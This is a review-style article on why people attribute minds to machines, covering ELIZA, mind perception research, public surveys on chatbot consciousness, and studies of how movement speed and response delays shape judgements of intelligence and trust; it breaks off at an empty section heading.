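# Seeing human traits in AI: why machines are judged slow, primitive or worthy of reverence, and how this affects the perception of risk

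## What does it mean to see human traits in a machine?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings, intentions or judgement to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize gods, pets, cars and the weather, and since the 1960s they have done the same with computer programs that answer in ordinary language. Few of the people who use a chatbot or a robot know how it works inside, so they judge how capable and how dangerous it is partly by what they know of other people.

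### ELIZA

An early and well-known case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote between 1964 and 1966. A user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter linked to a mainframe computer, and the program typed a reply. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) stress that ELIZA was a general platform that could run different sets of rules, or scripts. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's own words as questions.

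Weizenbaum (1966) described how his program *ELIZA* produced its replies. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, and tried that keyword's templates until one fitted. For the sentence "It seems that you hate me", a fitting template picked out "you", "me" and whatever stood between them. A second rule dropped the opening, swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb in place of "hate" would have been handled the same way, because the rule did not depend on the verb's meaning. When the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50 words.

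According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, students and colleagues who tried the program in Weizenbaum's office told it about problems in their lives and relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy with it after he explained that it understood nothing. His secretary had watched him build it and knew that it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

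These are anecdotes, and the record behind them is incomplete and partly edited. Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, in which a young woman talks about her boyfriend and her father, exists in several versions. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares them and concludes that he tidied the text before publication. Nobody has established who the woman was, or whether she and the secretary were the same person. Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found the original code among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), they also found many previously unknown conversations that Weizenbaum had edited by hand.

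In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as an instrument for studying how people interpret a machine, not as a conversation partner. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper sketches possible experiments. In one, which he never ran, subjects know from the start that they are talking to a machine, and the experimenter finds out what they come to believe about it.

### Projection and mind perception

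Weizenbaum offered an explanation of why users saw knowledge and insight in ELIZA. If a patient tells a psychiatrist that he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users assumed the same when the program gave similar replies, and so, he argued, they contributed the knowledge and insight themselves.

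Projection means inferring what a machine is like from what a person who behaved the same way would be like. Shrager points out that this is normal. People constantly fill gaps in each other's talk, could not hold a conversation otherwise, and usually correct wrong guesses easily. With a machine, the guess can go wrong in a more basic way, because the link between behaviour and mind that holds for people may not hold for machines.

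Mind perception is a broader term. It refers to how much mind an observer sees in something, regardless of how much it has, and it applies to people, animals and institutions as well as machines. In *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010), Waytz, Gray and colleagues give the example of the United States Supreme Court, which split five to four over whether corporations have a right to free speech. The dissenters objected that corporations have "no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires".

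People judge minds on two dimensions rather than one. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and experience is the capacity to sense and feel. The scheme comes from a survey that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007, in which respondents compared a range of characters. They rated an adult human high on both dimensions, God high on agency and low on experience, and a robot as having some agency and hardly any experience. The robot thus resembled God in seeming able to act but not to feel much.

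The dimensions also lead to different moral judgments. People hold a thing with agency responsible for what it does, and they grant rights to a thing with experience because it can suffer. Someone who calls a chatbot clever and someone who feels sorry for it both perceive a mind, but the first perceives agency and the second perceives experience.

### Why people anthropomorphize

People anthropomorphize some things and not others, and to varying degrees. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain this variation.

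One factor is the knowledge that comes to mind. Everyone knows their own mind from the inside and has long practice with other people's, while almost nobody knows robots as well. When something unfamiliar acts, people draw on what they know about humans, and they do so more readily if it has a humanlike face or way of moving. Knowing more about the thing itself reduces this tendency. Young children, who learn about themselves and other people first, anthropomorphize animals freely but do it less as they learn more about animals. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program but still wanted privacy, which suggests that the effect of such knowledge is limited.

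Another factor is what psychologists call effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. A car that responds exactly to the pedals seems mindless, but if it lurches forward when the driver brakes, it seems to have a mind of its own, because people most easily explain independent action as the result of a wish or an intention.

People also see human traits in things because they want company, which something with a mind can provide. Lonely people anthropomorphize pets and gadgets more than others do, and people made to feel lonely in experiments described their pets in more human terms.

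*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested in six studies whether the wish to predict how things will behave leads people to see human traits in them. In the first, a survey, the more trouble students had with their computers, the more they said that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). This could have other causes, since people who know little about computers may both run into more trouble and anthropomorphize more.

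The researchers next kept the devices the same and changed only the descriptions. Thirty-two people read about 30 gadgets, among them Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of the sleeper when the snooze button was pressed. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, and that the owner could not control which. The researchers told participants to take the questions literally and to rate from 1 to 7 how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69, even though participants found the unpredictable ones less attractive and less efficient.

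In a further experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum posed ten yes-or-no questions of their own to what they believed was the operating system of the robot Asimo. The answers were random, with five yeses and five noes for some visitors and eight yeses or eight noes for others. Visitors who got the even mix rated Asimo 1.87 out of 5 for humanlike mental states, compared with 1.57 in the mostly-yes group and 1.26 in the mostly-no group. Only the difference between the even-mix and mostly-no groups was statistically significant on its own.

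A rival explanation is that people think of humans as unpredictable, so an erratic device reminds them of a human. Two results count against it. When Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues asked 39 people which kind of movement is more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement. In another experiment, the robot's behaviour never varied. Sixty-three people watched videos of it doing things such as clearing a table, and some had to predict its next move for a dollar per correct answer. They rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7, while the others rated it at 1.65.

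Unpredictability consistently raised people's ratings, but they stayed low. In all three experiments, the average was closer to "not at all" than to the middle of the scale. The samples were small, and the gadgets and robots of the time could not hold a conversation.

The last study in the series tested whether anthropomorphism gives people the understanding they want from it. Forty-two participants watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and described two of them in human terms and two as a detached observer would. They felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had described in human terms. The researchers did not check whether the participants' predictions were accurate, so describing a machine in human terms might make a person more confident about it without improving their accuracy.

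### Behaviour, figures of speech and belief

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University showed that people can treat a machine as they would a person without believing it is one. In one experiment, people completed a lesson on a computer and then rated the computer's performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people are kinder about a teacher when speaking to that teacher. Afterwards the participants denied that they would be polite to a computer. Nass and his colleagues called the general finding "computers are social actors". They argued that language and turn-taking trigger social habits before people think about what the machine is.

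People treat machines socially in everyday life, both politely and rudely. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* observes that people thank the voice assistant Alexa and ask ChatGPT how it is. In a 2003 survey that Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues cite, 79% of people said they scolded their computers when the computers misbehaved, and 73% said they cursed them.

People who describe a machine in human terms don't always believe it has human traits. Someone who says that a printer "hates" them is usually speaking figuratively. In Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, calls human metaphors normal for a car or a ship, but thinks that people have to suppress them when the thing comes close to seeming human. With AI, figurative language is hard to tell apart from belief,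 partly because the technical vocabulary is full of human terms, as when programs "learn" and engineers "train" them. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (Blog of the APA, 2024) complains that experts seldom warn outsiders about this language.

A person sincerely believes that a machine has intentions or feelings if they still hold that view after thinking about it. Surveys of chatbot users try to measure this belief, but researchers cannot easily tell from a questionnaire whether people mean their answers literally. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues used a brain scanner to try to find out. Twenty-three people rated how far various gadgets had minds of their own. The unpredictable gadgets again scored higher, 2.73 against 1.58 on a five-point scale, and produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other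 people's minds. The researchers took this as a sign that the ratings were more than metaphor. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the same region also helps process rewards and errors of prediction.

The same episode can look different depending on which of these we mean. The secretary's request for privacy was social behaviour, and it does not show what she believed about the program. Weizenbaum also mentioned subjects who were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. They sincerely believed they were talking to a person, which is different from believing that a program can think.

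### When projection lowers the judgement

Projection can make a machine look worse as well as better, since an observer who compares it to a person will notice what it lacks. Weizenbaum described how this happens in conversation. A speaker who gets an odd reply first makes excuses for it, and may even think more highly of the partner. When the excuses pile up and contradict each other, the speaker may give up this view of the partner and decide that he is "not, after all, as smart as I thought he was".

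A judgement can also fall when the machine has done nothing wrong. In a 1962 article that Shrager reprints in part, Weizenbaum passed on a suggestion by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky: behaviour that an observer cannot follow seems intelligent, and once he understands it he feels slightly cheated and calls it "merely mechanical". The program performs exactly as well as before. (A different habit, mechanomorphism, begins from the stereotype of a machine and expects it to be rigid, literal and uncreative.)

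Robots that look almost human often provoke revulsion, a reaction known as the uncanny valley. Waytz, Gray and colleagues list several possible reasons. The robot's features may look abnormal or remind people of death, or its mind may seem disturbingly incomplete because it appears to have agency but no feelings. Similarly, people who seem to lack warmth and feeling strike others as robotic, cold and cruel.

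The same habit can therefore lead people to overrate a machine or to underrate it. A person who talks fluently about a subject usually knows it, and someone who gets an easy question wrong usually cannot answer harder ones. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, and neither inference is safe for these systems. A user may trust a wrong answer because it is fluent, or dismiss abilities the system has because it made a silly mistake.

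### Risk and threat

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It may be higher or lower than the actual risk, and two people with the same facts can judge the same risk differently.

The risk of using an AI product is different from the perceived threat of AI in general. A person deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice about a medicine, or to get into a driverless car, is judging the risk of using one product. The harm would be a wrong dose or a crash, and the person can avoid it by not using the product. Perceived threat is the belief that AI in general may harm people, for instance by taking their jobs or slipping out of human control, and refusing to use a product gives little protection against that. A person can have one concern without the other. Someone may use a chatbot every day without worry and still fear where the technology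 is heading, while someone else may refuse to use one because it makes mistakes and, for the same reason, doubt that it could threaten anyone.

Seeing a mind in AI could affect people's views of a particular product and of the technology in general differently. A user who sees agency in a driverless car may trust it to handle the road. But agency also makes it conceivable that a machine could intend harm, and intended harm feels worse. In research that Waytz, Gray and colleagues review, an electric shock hurt more when someone gave it on purpose than by accident. If seeing a mind in AI reassures people about a product but alarms them about the technology, a survey with only a general question about whether AI is "risky" could average the two reactions and find no effect.

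## How many people think chatbots have minds?

Between about one in ten and three in four people think chatbots have minds, depending on the survey. Some of this variation reflects real differences between groups of people, but much of it comes from how researchers ask the question and count the answers.

### Ratings on a scale

In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults about OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Participants read a short description of it and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). In 2024, Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that 67% of participants attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto said that for most of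 the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

The ratings don't support a claim that strong. They averaged 25.6, and the 67% includes everyone who chose a number above 1, so a person who picked 3 counts as much as one who picked 100.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) put the same question to 410 US adults in July and August 2024. This time 57% chose a number above 1. The median rating was only 6, but a minority with high ratings pulled the average up to 21.5. Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 specific capacities, using a similar scale. Capacities related to intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, averaged 59, while feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt averaged 12.

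A larger study in Poland, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, used the same kind of scale with an online panel of 1,736 people and found that 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. That figure again includes everyone from people with a faint suspicion that ChatGPT is conscious to people who are certain of it. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning respondents were slightly less so.

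### Yes-or-no questions

Far fewer people say yes when researchers ask them directly. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the US nonprofit Sentience Institute has run since 2021, includes the question "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient?" Respondents can answer yes, no or not sure. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, 18% of 1,232 US adults said yes. In November 2026, about 17% of 1,344 did, according to the institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The change is smaller than the margin of error, which is about three points.

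People are less likely to say that a particular AI is sentient than that some AI is. In a supplementary AIMS survey in 2023, 20% said that at least some current AIs were sentient, but only 10% said that ChatGPT was. The survey defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. Many of those who think some AIs are sentient evidently have a system other than ChatGPT in mind.

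Other pollsters have asked about intentions, which belong to agency. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 survey that asked 353 US adults how far they believed their main AI assistant "has intentions". Thirty-seven percent said it probably or definitely did, 47% said it probably or definitely did not, and 16% were not sure. The margin of error is 6.8 points, so the sample is too small to establish that sceptics outnumber believers. The 37% is about twice the share who call some AI sentient, which fits the general tendency to grant machines more agency than experience. But respondents to this survey could also choose "probably", which is easier to say than a plain yes.

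The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, has surveyed thousands of people in more than 70 countries. In its *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*, 36.3% of respondents said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Because the question combines these two experiences, the figure would include someone who once felt understood by a chatbot but doesn't think it is conscious.

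In the same project, between 93% and 100% of respondents in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement calling AI a well-oiled machine without consciousness, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. Adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, made AI seem conscious to 58.3% of respondents, while statements of empathy did so for 36.5%. Similarly, in the earlier experiments with gadgets, people saw more mind in devices that seemed to act on their own.

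### How one set of answers gives two results

The number of people who think chatbots have minds depends heavily on how researchers count them. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's consciousness from 1 to 100 and then answer the question "Is it conscious?"

| People | Rating | Above the bottom of the scale? | Is it conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | No | No |
| 35 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 15 | 50 | Yes | Not sure |
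| 10 | 90 | Yes | Yes |

In the same group of people, 60% attribute some consciousness to the chatbot if a researcher counts every rating above 1, but 10% do if the researcher counts yes answers. The group's median rating is 6 and its average is 19.

The 35 people who chose 6 account for most of the difference. They might think there is a small chance that the chatbot is conscious, or be certain that it is very faintly conscious. Some people also avoid the ends of any scale. A single number cannot distinguish these possibilities, although the word "clearly" at both ends of Colombatto and Fleming's scale suggests that the numbers in between express doubt.

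Colombatto and colleagues recruited their 410 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. A few months later, in 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, asked 1,510 people from the same website the AIMS question. Only 11% said that sentient AI already existed, 25% were not sure and 64% said no. The first two groups together make up 36%, well below the 57% in the earlier study who rated ChatGPT above 1. The studies worded their questions differently and sampled different people, but it seems that some people who would answer "no" will still move a slider off the bottom when rating ChatGPT.

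The source of the sample also matters, though less. Pauketat and colleagues asked the same question of 1,099 people chosen to match the US population more closely, including by education and income. Of these, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. In the Prolific sample, a clear majority said no, and the difference was mostly that fewer people were undecided.

### Chatbots, robots and self-driving cars

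People see more mind in some kinds of AI than in others. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, among them a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each participant rated 13 of these, chosen at random and each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. For agency, they rated from 0 to 100 how far the thing could plan and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. For experience, they rated its capacity for pain and for pleasure.

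All the AI systems scored above inanimate objects on agency. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, scored highest, about level with a chicken. Scores for experience were much lower. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. Jennie, a robot dog, scored highest of the AIs but far below an ant.

Ladak and colleagues also measured moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, by asking how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Of the AIs, participants rated a Tesla car with the company's Full Self-Driving software highest, about level with a chimpanzee, and a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner lowest. Cicero, which ranked first on agency, came fairly low. Participants may have been partly rating the possible damage, since a car can kill someone and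 an AI that plays board games cannot. If so, how much people blame a machine is a poor guide to how much mind they see in it.

These participants also came from Prolific, so the ratings may be somewhat lower than a sample closer to the general population would give.

### AI researchers and the public

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found only a modest gap between public and expert views, though the public is sometimes said to be far more credulous. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. They defined subjective experience in an AI as perceiving and feeling things from a viewpoint of its own, and asked for probabilities instead of a yes or no.

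The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public at 5%. The averages were higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority in both groups gave high estimates. For 2034 the medians were 25% among researchers and 30% among the public, and for 2100 they were 70% and 60%. The difference between the two groups' forecasts over time was not statistically significant. But the public thought it more likely that AI would never have subjective experience (a median of 25%, against 10% for researchers).

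The public and researchers disagreed more about what a machine needs to do certain jobs. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but no more than half of the researchers thought this about any task on the list. The public's answer is consistent with projection, since every human therapist has feelings. This belief could also lead people to underrate AI, because someone sure that a machine feels nothing may conclude that it cannot do the work.

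People are also more sceptical about consciousness in a specific machine, even an imaginary one, than in forecasts about AI in general. In the experiments reported in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 participants in total imagined meeting future systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, they attributed about as much consciousness to the most advanced of these as to an ant. Ratings rose if experts vouched for the system's consciousness or if it had a body, and rose most if it had gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories. The more advanced systems received many very low ratings and many very high ones. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) attributes the contrast with the more open-minded forecasts to the framing of the question, since it is easier to accept that some AI will have feelings by 2100 than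 that a particular system has them now.

### Does using a chatbot make it seem conscious?

In Colombatto and Fleming's first survey, people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Colombatto took this as evidence of the power of language, since "a conversation alone" can make a machine seem to have a mind. But a correlation in a single survey could equally arise because people who already see a mind in a chatbot may enjoy it more and so use it more. Loneliness could also lead people both to use chatbots more and to see minds in them.

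In the later survey, however, Colombatto and colleagues found no significant link between how often people used chatbots and how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. They did find a link with the use of companion apps such as Replika, which simulate a friend or partner. Each step up an eight-step scale of companion use, from never to more than once a day, went with 4.5 more points on the 100-point consciousness scale. People who want company may be readier to see a mind in any machine that talks, or using a companion app may change how they see other chatbots. The survey cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

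Experiments give some support to the idea that even brief contact with a chatbot affects how much of a mind people see in it. In a 2023 study by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, described by Ladak and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its answers to three short prompts. Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned participants to rate ChatGPT's consciousness either before or after a quiz in which they received advice attributed to it. Those who took the quiz first gave an average rating of 24.2, compared with 18.7 for the others, but the evidence for a difference was inconclusive in a second statistical test.

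Belief in AI sentience has not grown with chatbot use, which suggests that ordinary use does not have a strong and lasting effect on it. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that 49% of them used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Yet the AIMS figure for sentience was the same in November 2026 as in late 2024. The Sentience Institute also found that the number of people who saw emotions and feelings in AI rose between 2021 and 2023 but fell back by 2026, even as worry about harm from AI grew.

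Overall figures can stay steady while individuals change their views, because some users may start to see a mind in chatbots while others stop after watching them make mistakes. The effect of exposure is hard to untangle. Pauketat and colleagues found that 64% of their Prolific sample had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of their more representative sample, yet the Prolific sample saw less mind in AI. However, individuals who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it. On present evidence, a short encounter probably raises the ratings a little, and there is no sign that everyday use has convinced the general population that chatbots have minds. None of these surveys randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for several months, which would be needed to settle the question.

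### What people mean by their answers

These percentages are not evidence of whether chatbots are conscious. They are also an uncertain measure of what people believe, because respondents may not mean their answers literally. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that researchers have nevertheless treated such answers as beliefs, and gives Colombatto and Fleming's survey as an example.

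Respondents may also understand the words differently from the researchers. According to Live Science, Colombatto and Fleming's results indicated that non-experts do not understand phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, as a psychologist or neuroscientist would. A respondent might call ChatGPT conscious because it is clever or keeps track of a conversation.

People can rate a chatbot low for consciousness and still think it is capable. The people who gave ChatGPT an average of 12 for feelings gave it 59 for intelligence, and the intelligence rating bears more directly on what they expect it to be able to do.

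## Does a machine's speed change how intelligent it seems?

A machine's speed affects how intelligent it seems, but the effects are mostly small and go in different directions. People see the most mind in things that move at about human speed. A delay before a machine gives a prediction or an answer lowers people's opinion of the result in some experiments and raises it in others.

### Movement at a human pace

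Timescale bias is the tendency to see more mind in things that move at about human speed than in faster or slower things. Plants turn towards the light so slowly that hardly anyone thinks they want to, but in a time-lapse film they can look as if they do. When an athlete moves very fast, a viewer may need a slow-motion replay to see what the athlete intended. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies that tested whether people see the most mind in things that move at speeds between these extremes.

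The research began with a survey in which 240 students and pedestrians each rated some of 22 familiar targets, most of them animals. They marked one 115-millimetre line to show how fast the target moves and another to show how much it appears to have a mind. Humans averaged 68 millimetres for movement and 108 for mind, and a rock averaged 13 and 6. The further a target's speed was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups surveyed. Among targets with brains, a curve that peaked at middling speeds accounted for 37% of the differences in perceived mind, compared with 6% for a straight line. An animal's brain weight did not predict the ratings.

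People know much more about dogs and hummingbirds than how fast they move, so the researchers next showed unfamiliar things at different speeds. Sixty-three students watched nine short films of robots, moving shapes and action figures such as a plastic Godzilla. Each student saw three films at roughly human speed, three at less than half that speed and three at two and a half to eight times that speed. They rated how conscious and intelligent each figure seemed, how intentional its behaviour was and how much it thought about what it was doing.

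The students attributed the most mind to figures that moved at human speed. Speed accounted for about 15% of the variation within their ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.15). The fastest figures got the lowest ratings, and Morewedge and colleagues suggested that very fast movement may make something look automated. But the fast films lasted 3 seconds on average and the slow ones 88, so the students also had much less time to watch a fast robot.

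Because changing the speed of a film can also make movement look unnatural, the researchers next filmed real people walking down a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at different speeds. Forty-nine students each watched three walkers and rated their intelligence, competence and mind. The first walker they saw moved at about 2.4, 4.9 or 7.3 kilometres per hour. Again the students gave the highest ratings at the normal speed, and speed accounted for 26% of the variation within their ratings. The result held when the researchers counted only the first walker, whom the students could not yet compare with the others, though speed then accounted for 18% of the variation. This time the slowest walkers got the lowest ratings.

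To remove the difference in viewing time, the last study showed all 94 students a 35-second cartoon in which a purple blob oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, while the cartoon people behind it moved at that speed, a third of it or 3.3 times it. Students saw more mind in the blob when it kept pace with the people, which suggests that they judged its speed by comparison with its surroundings. But this study, which had the best control over what people saw, also gave the weakest result. The effect was small, explaining 4% of the variation, and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

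Morewedge and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that guessing the intentions of something that moves at our own pace is useful because we can respond to it, whereas we can't outrun something very fast and don't need to predict something very slow. The second is that people may see more mind in whatever resembles themselves. Either explanation could apply to a warehouse robot. Neither was designed for software, though some writers also use the bias to argue that people wrongly imagine AI working at a human pace.

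### Does normal speed suggest a mind, or a nicer person?

Morewedge and colleagues opened their paper with the comedian George Carlin's joke that anyone who goes slower than you is an idiot and anyone who goes faster is a maniac. Both words are insults, so people might dislike anyone who moves at an unusual speed and judge them less intelligent as part of a generally poor impression. Psychologists call this spillover from one judgement to others a halo effect.

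Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, found a way to test whether a normal walking speed makes people see more mind in a walker or simply like him more. Scheming and deceiving take thought, just as being clever does. If people see more mind in him, he should seem more scheming as well as more clever. If they simply like him more, he should seem less scheming.

In a pilot study, 51 students watched the films of walkers from the earlier research. In the main study, 96 students watched them and rated each walker from 1 to 7 on 16 traits, half of them desirable and half undesirable.

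| Average rating | Slow walker | Normal walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All desirable traits | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| All undesirable traits | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| Smart | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Clever | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
| Scheming | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |

Students rated walkers at normal speed higher on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones, as a halo effect would predict. Their general feeling about a walker accounted for about 63% of the link between odd speed and undesirable traits, and about 22% of the link between odd speed and desirable ones. The biggest differences were in traits such as patience, helpfulness and loneliness, rather than intelligence. Fast walkers seemed exactly as smart as those at normal speed, and ratings of "clever" hardly varied.

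These students rated only people, so a halo effect may not explain why the earlier participants saw less mind in fast robots. Someone who finds a hurried pedestrian unpleasant may not feel the same about a fast machine, since it may have been built to be fast.

The effect may also depend on extreme speeds. In *Attributing Mind to Others*, an undergraduate thesis at Union College, Zhuzha (2011) pointed out that hardly anyone walks as slowly or as fast as the people in the original films. She timed students on their way to a survey box to find their normal walking speed, then filmed people walking at 3.9, 4.7 and 5.7 kilometres per hour. Sixty-four students rated the walkers' mental capacities, and the averages were almost identical, at 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7. Students did not see more mind in people who walked at their own speed, which counts against the idea that they used themselves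 as the standard. They did see more mind in walkers they liked.

The thesis had only about 21 students for each speed, so it could easily have missed a small effect, though it would probably have detected one as large as the original study found between groups. Zhuzha also removed all other pedestrians from the scene. The blob cartoon suggests that people judge something's speed relative to its surroundings, so removing the pedestrians could have weakened the effect as much as narrowing the range of speeds did. Timescale bias probably occurs only when a pace is conspicuously odd. Many machines operate at such a pace, but the only evidence about robots comes from a few short films and 63 students.

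### Slow people and slow algorithms

A chatbot has no body, so users notice its speed mostly through response latency, the time between a question and the start of the answer. With people, a delay can suggest doubt or effort. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which someone who instantly decided to keep a lost wallet seemed more dishonest than someone who hesitated first. In another, people thought a painting was better if they believed the artist had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4.

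In seven studies with 1,928 people in total, Efendić and colleagues mostly found that people preferred predictions a machine had made quickly. If people judged machines as they judge other people, they would have preferred the slower predictions.

In the first two studies, 606 people imagined that they were university admissions officers predicting how well students would do, or sales officers predicting how much of a product would sell. They consulted either a colleague or StatCast, a statistical algorithm. For each prediction, they read how long it had taken, for example "after only a couple of seconds" or "after a long pause", and rated its accuracy. People thought a colleague's slow predictions were more accurate than fast ones, with standardized effects of 0.25 and 0.15. They thought the algorithm's slow predictions were less accurate than its fast ones, with smaller effects of 0.11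 and 0.14, and were less willing to adopt them as their own.

In a third study, 486 people rated the accuracy of predictions on a seven-point scale. Slower predictions greatly improved a colleague's rating, from 3.34 to 4.85, but slightly lowered the algorithm's, from 4.91 to 4.69. Even the slow algorithm was rated far more accurate than the fast colleague.

People judged a slow algorithm more harshly as they saw more of its forecasts. Efendić and colleagues gave 236 people real forecasts for 12 football matches in the English Championship. Half the participants read that the algorithm had produced every forecast quickly, and the other half read that it had produced every forecast slowly. Participants rated the quality of the fast forecasts 4.77 out of 7 for the first match and 4.74 for the last. Ratings of the slow forecasts fell from 4.33 to 3.96.

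People also acted on these impressions when they had money at stake. In the final study, 200 people saw 12 football forecasts, each shown with the number of seconds it had supposedly taken. The fast forecasts were listed at about 1 to 3 seconds and the slow ones at about 11 to 13. Participants picked three forecasts and earned five pence for each correct one. Of the 600 picks, 381 (63.5%) were fast forecasts. Americans favoured fast forecasts more strongly than Britons did (67.6% against 59.3%) and also knew less about the league, which suggests that people rely more on speed when they have little other information.

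Another experiment in the series tested whether quick answers make people more willing to rely on an algorithm or slow ones make them less willing. The 200 participants were more inclined to ignore a slow prediction and ask a colleague (3.90 out of 7) than a fast one (3.48). A separate group of 50 who read nothing about speed averaged 3.54, close to the figure for fast predictions. People seem to expect an algorithm to be fast, so its speed affects their judgment only when it is slow.

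### Effort and difficulty

Efendić and colleagues explained the difference between people and algorithms by how hard observers believe the task is for each. A delay suggests effort in both cases, which is a good sign if the task is hard enough to need it. If the task is easy, effort adds nothing and may suggest that something is wrong.

The study with 486 people tested this explanation. Some 81% of those asked about humans said predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% of those asked about algorithms said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants also rated slow predictions as taking more effort, whether they came from a colleague or from StatCast. The more effort they saw in a colleague's prediction, the more accurate they thought it was, but for StatCast, their ratings of effort and accuracy were unrelated.

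This explains why a delay does not help an algorithm, but not why it hurts. If people thought StatCast's effort had no bearing on accuracy, seeing more of it should not have changed their opinion of the prediction. Efendić and colleagues acknowledged this gap and suggested that people may take slowness in a machine as a sign of a bug.

Two further studies, with 100 people each, varied the difficulty of the task. Participants read either that the predictor had nine or ten useful pieces of information about a student or employee, which made the prediction easy, or that it had only one or two, which made it very difficult. When the prediction was difficult, people judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they judged slow predictions less accurate in one study and saw no difference in the other. The pattern was similar whether the predictor was a colleague or an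 algorithm.

Difficulty did not explain everything, because participants in both studies still responded differently to a colleague's delays than to an algorithm's. In a supplementary study, when Efendić and colleagues described the predictor as having average expertise, people judged slow predictions more accurate whether they came from a human or an algorithm. When they described it as an expert, speed made no difference. The preference for fast algorithms therefore easily disappears or reverses, even within one research programme that used similar materials.

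### When a slower algorithm does better

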